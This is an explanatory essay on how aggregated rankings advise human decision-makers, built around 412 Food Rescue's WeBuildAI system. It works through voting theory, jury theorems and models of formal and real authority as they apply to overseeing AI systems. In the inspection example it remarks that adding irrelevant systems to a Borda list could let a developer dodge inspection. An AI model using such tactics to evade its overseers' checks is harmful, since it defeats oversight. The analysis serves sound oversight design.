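# Advisory Collective Rankings and Authorised Human Decisions in AI Oversight

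## How a computed ranking comes to advise a human decision

An aggregate ranking orders or scores a set of options by combining many inputs, such as votes, reviewers' marks, the outputs of several AI models or recorded facts about a case. Organisations use such rankings to advise decision-makers. A judge setting bail may see a risk score, and an official at a research funder may see applications listed in order of reviewers' marks. In both cases a person makes the decision and may go against the ranking. How much that person influences the outcome in practice is a question for voting theory, psychology and administrative law, and it has become pressing as AI systems produce more of the advice.

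412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and canteens would otherwise throw away. When a donor calls, an employee called a dispatcher picks a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer who has seen the job on the charity's app delivers the food. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built a ranking system for the charity, which they describe in *WeBuildAI*. They found that dispatchers had been sending 70% of the donations to 20% of the recipient organisations. The imbalance was unintended and arose because each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place on a busy day, and dispatchers tended to choose what was convenient and to remember the organisations they had dealt with recently.

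The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly and reduce its dispatchers' work, but the staff were unsure how to weigh need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier districts, so sending food to the nearest taker shortens volunteers' drives but favours richer neighbourhoods. To send it where poverty is worst, the charity has to find people willing to drive further. No calculation yields the right balance between need and distance, so the researchers asked the people whom the choice affects.

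The initial group had 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donors. The work took a year. Fifteen participants completed all the individual sessions, and the other eight completed only the first one or two before their jobs or schedules changed. The people who eat the food did not take part directly. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them, and that staff of the recipient organisations spoke for their interests.

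### From 23 opinions to one list

Each participant began by answering 40 to 50 questions, choosing each time which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. Eight factors described each choice: travel time, the number of clients the organisation serves, its neighbourhood's food access, median income and poverty rate, the weeks since its last donation, its donations over the past three months, and whether the food was a common kind (bread or produce).

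The researchers used the answers to fit a model of how that person chooses. The model gives person *i* a list of weights β*ᵢ*, one for each factor. The person's utility for a recipient with features *x* is drawn from a normal distribution centred on β*ᵢ*·*x*, the weighted sum of the features. In the lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the system's designers, sets the variance of each utility at one half, so the difference between two independent draws has a variance of one. The probability that person *i* prefers recipient *x* to recipient *y* is therefore Φ(β*ᵢ*·(*x* − *y*)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If two recipients hardly differ on anything the person cares about, this probability is close to one half. The researchers fitted the model by finding the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable.

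In a second session, participants wrote out their rule by hand, giving points for each factor. In a third, they saw both models without being told which was which, along with how well each predicted their answers to 50 new questions. They then chose the one that represented them better. Ten of the fifteen chose the fitted model, and five chose their own rule.

The two methods could produce rather different views from the same person, so what enters the ranking as that person's view depends partly on how the researchers asked for it. One of the charity's employees wrote a rule that favoured poor neighbourhoods, but when she compared pairs she thought of the day's work and favoured short trips. She kept the model fitted to her comparisons because it was closer to practice. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his own rule, although it had predicted only 76% of his answers and the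 fitted model 90%, because he thought that policy should come from principles rather than individual cases.

For every new donation, each of the 23 models ranks all the possible recipients. A voting rule called the Borda count then merges the 23 rankings into one. If there are *m* options, an option gets *m* − *k* points each time a voter ranks it in place *k*, and the point totals determine the final order. In an example from Lee and colleagues, one voter ranks three options *a*, *b*, *c*, and another ranks them *b*, *c*, *a*. Option *a* gets 2 + 0 points, *b* gets 1 + 2 and *c* gets 0 + 1, so the merged order is *b*, *a*, *c*.

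The researchers chose the Borda count because it is simple and tolerates noise, which matters when the voters are imperfect models of people. Procaccia states informally that errors in predicting the voters' rankings are unlikely to swap two options if their true Borda scores are far enough apart. This result does not cover options with nearly equal scores. The rule also has faults. For example, an option with no chance of winning can change the order of the leading options.

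The votes are also weighted by group. All participants but one thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, and on average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Each group's share is split among its members, so with three employees and six donors, one employee's model has about 15% of the voting power and one donor's model has less than 2%.

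### What the dispatcher sees

About five seconds after a donation comes in, the dispatcher's screen shows the top twelve organisations for the dispatcher to read before choosing a recipient. Each entry lists the organisation's Borda score, the highest possible score, and the organisation's average rank within each stakeholder group. The display also highlights standout features. For example, a poverty rate in the top tenth of all recipients appears in yellow.

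Almost all participants liked that a person had the last word, most of them because a dispatcher might know something the algorithm did not cover. One employee gave the example of a place whose people love peaches and bake pies with them. The list combines 23 opinions, but all 23 models use the same eight factors, so even a unanimous vote carries no information about any other factor. Other participants, by contrast, hoped the list would restrain a dispatcher who had favourites.

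The employees who oversee the matching hold nearly half of the voting power, so when one of them finds the list sensible, she is partly agreeing with herself. Her agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the votes had come from strangers. The average ranks for each group help by showing her where volunteers or recipients differ from the staff. One volunteer, who cared more about poverty and food access than the staff did, hoped that they would notice the difference and think again. An employee said that she might use those ranks to break a tie. The cut-off at twelve often excludes every group's first choice, and seven participants asked to see those first choices as well.

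### A test of the ranking without the dispatcher

Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations the charity had handled between March and August 2018 and compared its allocations with the dispatchers'. They measured evenness with the Gini index, on which 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all. The dispatchers' allocations scored 68, the algorithm's 42, and random allocation 32. The half of the organisations that received least got about 5% of the donations from the dispatchers and would have got about 20% from the algorithm. The algorithm would also have sent food to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% rather than 18.3%. The median distance would have fallen slightly, from 6.15 miles to 5.5, although the charity had feared that fairer allocation would increase mileage.

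These good results come from comparing the algorithm alone with dispatchers who had no list. The researchers had designed an arrangement in which a dispatcher reads the list and then decides, and the comparison did not test it. A dispatcher with the list might do about as well as the algorithm, ignore the list and do as before, or improve on it by catching the cases where the eight factors are misleading. The simulation also made the algorithm's task easier than it would be in practice. It allowed for opening hours and the types of food that an organisation takes, but a real dispatcher also has to reach someone on the telephone who will accept the delivery.

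Lee and colleagues reported no trial with dispatchers at work. In the last individual session, participants, including employees, tried the tool on a researcher's laptop, and the researchers said their next step was to deploy it in the field. In the spring of 2026, Procaccia was still presenting the results on historical data. Lee's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin mentions work on scaling up the method on its *Current Projects* page, but no trial with dispatchers. None of these accounts shows how the ranking would change what dispatchers do.

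### Rankings from judgments and rankings from data

Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now work with a different kind of ranked list. The charity uses a software platform, Food Rescue Hero, which by July 2024 had a feature named Suggested Nonprofits. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, the feature grew out of research with Lee and a colleague. It removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves up those that are near the donor or have not received anything for a while. The platform's account mentions no stakeholder models or votes. The feature does not use local figures on food insecurity, because the available figures do not cover all the areas where the platform's partners work.

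The two lists look alike on a screen but are built from different inputs. WeBuildAI produces a judgment-based aggregate, which combines the opinions of several people or models. Suggested Nonprofits is a data-based aggregate, which combines recorded features of a case, as a credit score does. WeBuildAI ranks an organisation first because particular people, with particular weights, would have preferred it, while Suggested Nonprofits does so because the organisation is close by and has waited a long time. Somebody still had to decide that waiting should count, and how much, but no vote records that choice. The charity also uses a judgment-based ranking from *RescueLens* (2025), a system that uses a language model to sort volunteers' comments into seven categories. Once a month, it sends the staff ranked lists of donors and recipients that draw on the accumulated comments.

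Ridge, the platform's director of partner success, writes in *People Over Algorithms* that the organisations in the lowest quarter by number of rescues have doubled their count since Suggested Nonprofits began. This evidence comes from real dispatching, but it is the platform's own figure and Ridge gives no comparison group. Organisations selected for a low count in one period also tend to do better in the next, whatever the software does.

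Ridge also lists things dispatchers know that are not in a database, such as that the shelter is overcrowded because of the rain, or that the manager of the community centre picks up her daughter from school at half past two on Tuesdays. She bases her argument for keeping people in charge on this kind of knowledge. Food Rescue Hero, however, says one advantage of the list is that new dispatchers depend less on what their colleagues know. Both claims may be true, but a new employee who learns the job from the list is the person least able to tell when it is wrong.

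### Advisory, default and binding

The dispatcher is the authorised decision-maker, meaning the person or body that has the legal or organisational power to decide and answers for the result. If she sends the food somewhere other than the recommended place, that is an override. How much she must do to override the ranking depends on the strength the organisation has given it.

An advisory ranking only informs the decision. Both lists of recipients at 412 Food Rescue are advisory, since no food moves until a dispatcher chooses. A default ranking takes effect unless someone overrides it. The charity could turn its list into a default by automatically sending each donation to the top organisation unless a dispatcher stepped in within ten minutes. The dispatcher would have the same list and the same power, but doing nothing would count as agreeing. A binding ranking determines the outcome.

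Food Drop, a programme in Indiana that finds food banks for truckloads that a buyer has rejected, is close to the binding end. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) describes the platform that replaced an employee's manual matching in April 2024. Psomas had also worked on WeBuildAI. A driver fills in a form, and the algorithm chooses between the food bank nearest the truck and the one nearest its destination, picking the one whose clients have received less so far. That food bank gets a text message and may refuse, in which case the platform looks for another recipient. A person takes over only after a fifth refusal. The food bank can turn down the load but has no say in who gets it instead, so its refusal is not an override in the sense used above.

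### Two senses of AI oversight

"AI oversight" refers to two different activities, and aggregate rankings appear in both. In the first, a person checks an AI system's recommendation about something else, such as food or bail, before anyone acts on it. The dispatcher does this with the list, and a caseworker might do it with a risk score. In the second, a body decides what may be done with AI systems themselves, such as whether a company may release a model or a public agency may buy one. The advice may come from a panel of experts, a set of test scores or a public leaderboard. Applying evidence from one activity to the other requires an argument, because the decisions differ. A dispatcher makes a hundred small choices a day and may learn from their results, while a release committee makes a few large ones, often with little time and with no two cases quite alike.

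Both kinds of decision-maker must nevertheless add more than the power to say no for the decision to be theirs. Suppose a dispatcher clicks on the first name a hundred times a day without looking at anything else. She has the authority and will answer for the result, but a script would send the food to the same places. This is rubber-stamping, approving a recommendation without examining the case. Now suppose a second dispatcher calls the shelter, asks how full it is, considers the pantry that came third, and also picks the first name every time. Their records would be identical, with no overrides, but only the second dispatcher would have sent the food elsewhere if the shelter had been full.

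## What a collective ranking can and cannot tell the person who decides

The dispatcher needs some idea of when it is worth calling the shelter. With a judgment-based ranking, that depends on how the system combined the opinions and how far they agreed. Voting theory has exact results on both points, and one small example illustrates most of them.

An official has time to inspect one of four AI systems, A, B, C and D. She asks five assessors to rank them by how urgently they need inspection. Three assessors answer A, B, C, D, and the other two answer B, C, D, A.

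### Two rules and two winners

With four options, Borda points run from three for a first place down to none for a last.

| System | Points from the three | Points from the two | Borda total | Majority votes against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | beats B, C and D, each by 3 to 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | beats C and D by 5 to 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 | beats D by 5 to 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | beats none |

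The Borda order is B, A, C, D, with B beating A by 12 points to 9. But three of the five assessors ranked A first, and a rule that compares the systems two at a time and follows the majority gives the order A, B, C, D.

If C and D are taken off the list, a first place is worth one point, so A gets three points and B gets two. A now wins, although no assessor has changed their mind. C and D had no chance of coming first, but the two dissenters had placed them between B and A, and each system in that position adds two points to B's lead. The developer of A could therefore avoid inspection by getting harmless systems added to the list.

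Neither result is a mistake. B has broader support, since nobody ranks it below second and two assessors put A last. But most of the panel think A is the most urgent case, and the two last-place rankings may mean little, because a ranking does not record whether those assessors thought A slightly less urgent than D or not urgent at all.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule avoids this kind of trouble when there are three or more options. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* states his theorem as five conditions that no rule can meet together. The rule must accept any combination of individual rankings, and it must always return a complete and consistent order. If everyone ranks *x* above *y*, the rule must too. Its order of *x* and *y* may depend only on how the individuals order those two. It may not copy one person's ranking regardless of the others.

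The Borda count violates the condition about pairs. If the two dissenters moved A from last place to second, still below B, A would have 13 points to B's 12. A would win even though no one had changed their preference between A and B. Majority comparison respects that condition but cannot guarantee a consistent order. It gives one for this panel, but not for three assessors who rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities of those assessors prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

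All five assessors put B above C and C above D, and both rules keep that order. Only A's position depends on the rule, so the difference between the rules doesn't make all collective rankings arbitrary. Rules can also produce different orders from real data. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun, 2025) merged five rankings of 20 American law schools and got different orders from the Borda count and from Copeland's rule, which counts wins in pairwise contests.

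Arrow's theorem means that someone has to decide which condition to give up, and the votes cannot be used to make that decision. If a software supplier set the rule, the supplier has in effect chosen between A and B, probably without knowing it. The official who answers for the inspection should choose the rule herself before the votes come in, because once she has seen them, choosing a rule amounts to choosing a winner.

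### When agreement is evidence

A collective ranking may also be evidence about a fact, such as which system is more dangerous. The main assumption of jury theorems, the mathematical results on this, is that one alternative is objectively correct (Dietrich and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*). There is probably no such fact about how a food charity should weigh need against distance. Agreement among WeBuildAI's participants usefully shows what they want, but it does not show that they are right.

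The Marquis de Condorcet published the original jury theorem in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems*, it applies when a majority decides between two options and the voters are independent and competent, meaning that each is right more often than not. If five independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine judges, the figure is 90%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further.

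The 84% is an average over close and one-sided votes. If the two options were equally likely to be correct before the vote, each vote for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by 7/3. In a three-to-two vote, two votes on each side cancel out, so the majority is right with a probability of 70%, the same as a single judge. A unanimous vote of five gives odds of about 69 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%. In the inspection example, if the assessors are independent, the panel's votes are weak evidence that A is more urgent than B and strong evidence that B is more urgent than C.

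Assessors are seldom independent. In a handbook chapter, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) argue that independence and competence are hard to justify together. Suppose all five assessors read the same file on each case. In 80% of cases the file is sound, and each assessor is right 80% of the time. In the other 20% it is misleading, and each is right only 30% of the time. Each assessor is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right 79% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if the assessors were independent. Adding assessors never raises that figure much above 80%, because a misleading file misleads most of a large panel. For any given file the assessors are independent, but when the file is misleading they are not competent, since each is more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the infallibility of huge groups, which many jury theorems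 imply, is an artefact of unjustified premises. They defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable.

The cost of shared errors can be put into a formula. Suppose *n* judges have errors of equal variance σ², with a correlation of *r* between any two judges. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For *k* independent judges it would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal gives

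*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are thus worth 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) points out that *k* cannot exceed 1/*r*, so at this correlation a panel of any size is worth at most two independent judges. In decision analysis, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

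The formula measures the precision of an average. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), who like Kohli found strongly correlated errors among AI judges, warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how often a majority will be right. Two invented panels of nine judges show why. In both, each judge is right 70% of the time and the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5. In the first panel, all nine judges copy a shared source in half of the cases and judge independently in the rest, and the majority is right 80% of the time. In the second, every judge is right in the easiest 54% of cases, and each is right 35% of the time in the rest. The majority is then right only 62% of the time, less often than a single judge. Whether more judges are better therefore depends on how the errors are distributed. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors are concentrated in a small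 group of judges, the measured correlation can fall while majority decisions become less reliable.

### When the assessors have seen an AI's advice

An AI's recommendation can lead several people to make the same error. *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, by Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, presents what they believe is the first formal model of merging human and AI rankings. Each person on a panel first forms a ranking alone. The AI then reveals its ranking, and each person either adopts the AI's top choice, with probability π, or keeps their own. The option with the most top choices wins. Before the AI reveals its ranking, the people are independent of one another and of the AI, so any dependence comes from copying.

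Karge and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the correct option wins. In their example, 50 people choose among three options and are on average at least 30 percentage points more likely to choose the correct option than either wrong one. Without an AI, the bound is 78.9%. If the AI is right 80% of the time and each person copies it with a probability of 5%, the bound rises to 82.7%. *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* presents an earlier version of the same researchers' model, in which the bound falls to 15.9% if the AI is right 20% of the time and each person copies it with a probability of 10%.

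These figures are worst-case guarantees, and the actual probabilities may be much higher. Suppose each of the 50 people picks the correct option about 53% of the time and each wrong one about 23% of the time, which fits the example. By a normal approximation, the panel is then right about 99% of the time without the AI, which can add almost nothing. In the earlier version, the guarantee falls as copying increases, even if the AI is always right. Karge and colleagues attribute this to the bound they borrowed, not to human–AI panels in general. Their results also cover only the top choice, not the rest of the ranking. In the model, good advice can help a panel even though it makes the members' errors more alike. Whether it helps depends on how accurate the AI is, how often people copy it and how accurate they were without it.

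### What one ordered list leaves out

Suppose the official receives only the Borda order, B, A, C, D. She would have received the same list if all five assessors had given that ranking, so she cannot tell that a majority ranks A above B, or that nobody disputes ranking C above D. The point totals are little help, because B leads A by three points even though a majority ranks A above B, while A leads C by only two points and a majority does rank A above C.

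The collective ranking also doesn't show the official where the assessors disagreed. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that disagreement among well-informed people on factual questions is evidence about how reliable their judgments are, rather than noise to be averaged away. A process that fails to record it therefore distorts how much confidence the result deserves. They add that agreement generally counts for more when people reach it by different lines of reasoning or from different evidence. Two assessors who put A last may know something the other three do not, for example that its developer has already withdrawn it from use. The vote counts them as two out of five whatever they know, so the official may learn most by calling one of them.

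Even if she gets every ballot, she may lack other information she needs. The assessors may not have known about a fifth system, E, which is more dangerous than the other four. The best course may be to inspect two systems briefly, or to inspect none and use the time for something else. Ranks are also relative, so the order could be the same whether the most urgent of the four systems is harmless or the least urgent needs inspection tomorrow.

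### Ranking only where the assessors agree

Kadekodi and colleagues propose selective preference aggregation, a method presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. It sorts options into tiers without ranking the options within a tier, so people who disagree need not be forced into a complete order. The user sets a limit on dissent, τ, between zero and one half. The ranking may place *x* in a higher tier than *y* only if no more than a share τ of the assessors prefer *y* to *x*. Among the tiered rankings that respect this limit, the method returns the one that ranks the most pairs of options.

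For each pair of options, in both directions, the algorithm counts the assessors who consider *x* at least as good as *y*. If their share exceeds τ, it draws an arrow from *x* to *y*, which means that *y* may not stand above *x*. Options whose arrows form a loop must share a tier, because none of them may stand above the one before it. The algorithm merges each loop into a tier and then orders the tiers so that the remaining arrows point from higher tiers to lower ones.

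When τ is below 2/5, the two dissenters among the five inspection assessors are enough to produce arrows from B, C and D to A. The other three assessors produce arrows from A to B, C and D, so all four systems end up in one tier. When τ is 2/5 or above, the dissenters' arrows to A disappear and the order is A, B, C, D. The official therefore sees either no ranking or a full one that may overrule two of the five assessors. This is a fair picture of the dispute over A, but the single tier leaves out the assessors' unanimous view that B is more urgent than C and C more urgent than D. The tiers cause this loss because A must be placed in one of them, and if B, C and D are in different tiers, any placement ranks A above or below at least one of them.

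A format that allows incomplete rankings could keep B, C and D in order and leave A unplaced. *Graph Aggregation* (2016), a mathematical study of how to merge networks of relations, notes that Arrow's theorem does not apply when rankings may be incomplete. However, an impossibility result applies again if the rankings must have a best or a worst option. This matters for an official who can inspect only one system, because that official wants the panel to name a best option.

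Kadekodi and colleagues tested their method on five datasets, ranging from five rankings of 175 computer science departments to 5,000 people's preferences among ten kinds of sushi. Even with the highest permitted dissent, the method found a single winner in only four datasets and a complete order in only one, the sushi data. That order required a τ of 0.48, so some of its comparisons may overrule nearly half of the people. When the researchers removed or reversed a tenth of the individual preferences, repeating this 100 times, no comparison in the selective rankings flipped. In the law-school data, by contrast, reversing a tenth of the preferences could flip 46% of the pairs under Kemeny's rule, a standard method that looks for the order with the least total disagreement. The researchers also proved that adding an option can merge tiers but never reverse a comparison, so adding systems could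 not move B above A once A stood in a higher tier.

Some of this stability comes from leaving pairs uncompared, since a ranking cannot reverse a comparison it never made. For the computer science departments, the most detailed selective ranking had three tiers and left 95.5% of the pairs uncompared. The method also counts a missing opinion against every possible order, so it may place all the options in a single tier if each assessor has seen only a few of them. Kadekodi and colleagues regard this caution as intentional, but they concede that it makes the method impractical for large tasks with sparse data.

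Someone must still choose τ. For a funder who can afford three proposals, Kadekodi and colleagues suggest the smallest value that leaves exactly three in the top tier. If no value does, the funder might fund fewer proposals or find money for more. A tied top tier also helps an official by showing her where the panel has left the choice to her.

### A majority with no shared reasons

Tiers and vote counts show how many people support a result, but not why they do. Suppose the official must inspect a system if and only if it can cause serious harm and its safeguards would fail to stop that harm. Three judges consider system A.

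| | Can cause serious harm? | Safeguards would fail? | Inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each judge's views are consistent. By two votes to one on each question, the panel holds that A can cause serious harm, that its safeguards would fail and that no inspection is necessary. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit popularised this problem as the discursive dilemma. In 2002 they proved that when a panel judges connected questions like these, no procedure that treats all judges alike and all questions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of collective answers for every combination of individual views.

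The official can break the deadlock by giving up one of these demands. She can ask the panel only about the two conditions and draw the conclusion herself, which gives "inspect", or ask only for the conclusion, which gives "do not inspect". The choice affects how often the panel is wrong and in which direction. Suppose the judges are independent and each is right 70% of the time on each condition. If both conditions hold, voting on the conditions leads to an inspection 61% of the time, compared with 49% for voting on the conclusion. If only one condition holds, voting on the conditions leads to an unnecessary inspection 17% of the time, compared with 11% for voting on the conclusion. An official who fears a missed danger more than an unnecessary inspection therefore has reason to ask about the conditions.

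The information shown with a ranking may also differ from the reasons behind it. WeBuildAI's screen highlights an organisation's unusually high poverty rate, but the models may have ranked the organisation highly because it was close by. The dispatcher may therefore be wrong to take the poverty rate as the voters' reason, even though the rate is accurate.

If the panel supplies only a result, the decision-maker may struggle to supply reasons for it afterwards. Suppose she accepts the vote against inspecting A and has to explain it. She could write that the safeguards would work or that A cannot cause serious harm, but the panel rejected each claim by two votes to one. She could write that the panel voted against inspection, which is true and may be a reason to trust the panel, but this would give the public no information about A. Anyone who challenged her decision could quote the panel's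 own answers on the two conditions.

The reply works if she examines the safeguards herself and concludes that they would hold. Her decision then has a coherent reason, but it comes from her own examination, and only Judge 2 shares it. She can't count the majority against inspection as support for that reason, because the other judge in that majority thinks the safeguards would fail.

She would also have to do this work before settling on the result, because the panel's papers contain an argument for either answer and an official who starts from the result will always find one to cite. Where the law requires her to give reasons, whether she reasoned first may affect whether her decision stands. One test is what she would do if her stated reason proved false. Suppose she cited A's safeguards as her reason for not inspecting it, and a new trial shows that they fail. She will now order the inspection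 if she relied on them. If she looks for another argument against inspecting A instead, she had let the panel's vote decide the matter before she wrote anything.

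## When advice takes over the decision, and when overriding it pays

An official who adopts the panel's vote before looking at system A still has the right to decide. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right formal authority and call effective control over the decision real authority. Their model shows how real authority can pass to an adviser while the official keeps all her formal authority. They had company boards and managers in mind, but a ranking that combines opinions or case data can take the adviser's place.

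### How an adviser comes to settle most decisions

A decision-maker and an adviser face at least three possible projects and at first cannot tell them apart. Each would lose so much from the worst project that neither would choose blindly. The decision-maker studies the projects and has probability *E* of learning what they are worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The adviser has probability *e* of learning what they are worth. The decision-maker's favourite project brings her a profit of *B*, while the adviser's favourite brings her α*B* on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his aims match hers.

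If she knows the projects, she picks her favourite, whatever he proposes. If only he knows them, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because α*B* is better than nothing. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her study. The adviser has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. With *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9, she settles 10% of the decisions, the adviser settles 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and in the other 9% nothing happens. She could have refused every one of his proposals. The EU's highest court reasoned along similar lines in its SCHUFA judgment, which treats a credit score as a decision in its own right if lenders rely on it heavily enough.

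In the model she chooses *E* herself. She studies until the burden of a little more study equals its benefit, which gives (1 − α*e*)*B* = *g*′(*E*). She therefore studies more when more is at stake, and less when the adviser knows more or shares her aims more closely. Suppose that *B* is 1, the burden of study, *g*(*E*), is *E*² and α is 0.9. Then *E* = (1 − 0.9*e*)/2. If the adviser knows the answer half of the time, she sets *E* at about 0.28 and he settles 36% of the decisions. If he knows it 90% of the time, *E* falls to about 0.1 and he settles 81%. His share more than doubles, partly because he knows more and partly because she studies less. Well-founded trust in a tool can therefore lead to rubber-stamping without laziness or bad faith.

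A heavy caseload has the same effect. If she has ten such decisions and the burden of studying them depends on the total amount of study, *E* in this example falls to about 1% for each. In another version of the model, a project earns nothing while she studies it, so she gives it a cursory look or none if it will soon be obsolete. Aghion and Tirole mention the outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document before getting involved. An official who first sees a ranking on the morning of the decision is in much the same position. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that even in a single case, a person may rationally accept an AI's answer when her own would be right more often, because working out an answer takes effort.

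Two features of the model limit what it implies for computed rankings. First, the adviser works less if his superior often overrules him, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to overload its managers somewhat, which preserves their subordinates' initiative. Reviewers on a panel may well react in the same way if an official ignores their marks, but a risk score doesn't, so the argument gives no reason to defer to one. Second, the model assumes that the adviser's favourite project never harms the decision-maker. Aghion and Tirole point out that if it might, even a decision-maker who knows nothing can refuse to sign until the adviser rules out the harmful projects, provided she can verify his evidence. An official who could never redo a panel's work can use her veto in this way.

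Override counts are a poor measure of who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest using them, with a correction for advisers who hold back proposals they expect to fail, but decision-makers with very different control can still overrule their advisers equally often. In a special case of their model, the decision-maker knows the projects with probability *E*, the adviser knows them with probability *e*, and they have the same favourite with probability α, so she overrules him with probability *Ee*(1 − α). With *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9 and α = 0.9, she controls a tenth of decisions and overrules him in 0.9% of all decisions. With *E* = 1, *e* = 0.9 and α = 0.99, she controls every decision, but the override rate is also 0.9%.

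### Advice that stops people looking

Losing control may be harmless if the advice is good, but good advice can lead people to find out less for themselves. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an employee who works with an AI. The employee studies less as the AI gets better, and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

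In a simple case of Athey and colleagues' model, an employee has the final say, shares her employer's aims completely, and would always find the right project if she worked alone. Her employer gives her an AI that finds it half of the time. Since the AI will often save her the trouble, she studies only enough to find it half of the time herself. Both fail in a quarter of cases, so the success rate drops from 100% to 75%. Any imperfect AI lowers the success rate in this case, though that figure leaves out the effort the employee saves. The loss would be smaller if her effort responded less to the AI. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may prefer a less reliable AI even when a more reliable one is available.

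Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study people who interpret advice correctly and then decide how much more to find out. They show that advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision if the world can be in only two states, such as a patient having a disease or not, but that it can with three. In their example, a patient has a 10% chance of being severely ill, a 30% chance of being low-risk and a 60% chance of being unsuitable for treatment. Treatment is worth 3, 1 and −3 in these cases, respectively. Without advice, the doctor orders tests before deciding. Advice can make her confident enough to skip them, even though the tests would have improved her decisions more than the advice does. She chooses only whether to treat, so limiting a decision to yes or no does not prevent this harm.

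### The arithmetic of overrides

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the decision-maker never overrules her adviser by mistake, because she is either fully informed or aware that she knows nothing. Real officials can be confident and wrong, so whether their overrides help depends on how often that happens.

Take a choice between two options, one of which is correct. The ranking puts the correct one first with probability *a*. The official rejects a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its correct ones. With only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and rejecting a correct one always gives the wrong answer. Her overrides remove (1 − *a*)*h* errors per case and add *af*, so they reduce errors if

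(1 − *a*)*h* > *af*.

More than half of her overrides have to be right. Suppose she catches 60% of the ranking's errors and rejects 12.5% of its correct answers.

| Per 100 cases | Ranking right 80% of the time | Ranking right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if she always accepts | 20 | 5 |
| Errors she catches | 12 | 3 |
| Errors she adds | 10 | about 12 |
| Errors that result | 18 | about 14 |

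The official is equally skilled in both columns, but she improves on the weaker ranking and nearly triples the errors of the stronger one. The condition can also be written as *a*/(1 − *a*) < *h*/*f*. Here *h*/*f* is 4.8, so her overrides stop helping once the ranking is right more than about 83% of the time. For her overrides to help when the ranking is right 95% of the time, she would have to wrongly reject fewer than about 3% of its correct answers. Field data are needed to determine whether the overrides of bail judges, for example, meet the condition.

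The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If the errors she catches do more than about four times as much harm as the ones she adds, her overrides reduce total harm even in the right-hand column. This could happen if she catches dangerous systems that the ranking passed as safe, while the errors she adds are unnecessary inspections. Having more options makes her overrides less useful, because she may reject a wrong recommendation and choose another wrong option. If she finds the right replacement only half the time, her overrides of the weaker ranking raise errors from 20 to 24.

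The least safe assumption is that *h* and *f* stay fixed as the ranking improves. Developers may remove the obvious errors first, leaving ones that are harder to spot, and Athey and colleagues' model suggests that the official will look less carefully. Both changes would lower *h*. But if she trusts the ranking more, she will also reject fewer of its correct answers. Suppose *h* and *f* both fall to a tenth of their former values. With the ranking that is right 95% of the time, errors then rise from 5 to about 6 instead of to 14. Her overrides do less harm because there are fewer of them, but they still add errors because *h*/*f* is unchanged. For her overrides to reduce errors, she has to become better at telling the ranking's errors from its correct answers, not just override less often.

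Both numbers are also averages over cases. A dispatcher who knows that the rain has filled the shelter has information the ranking lacks. In cases like that she might catch 90% of the errors and reject only 2% of the correct answers, and her overrides would help unless the ranking was right at least about 98% of the time. If an organisation banned all her overrides because they were harmful on average, it would lose these good ones too.

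### When going against the advice has its own price

A person may also think a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models advice that changes both what the decision-maker believes and how bad a mistake is for her.

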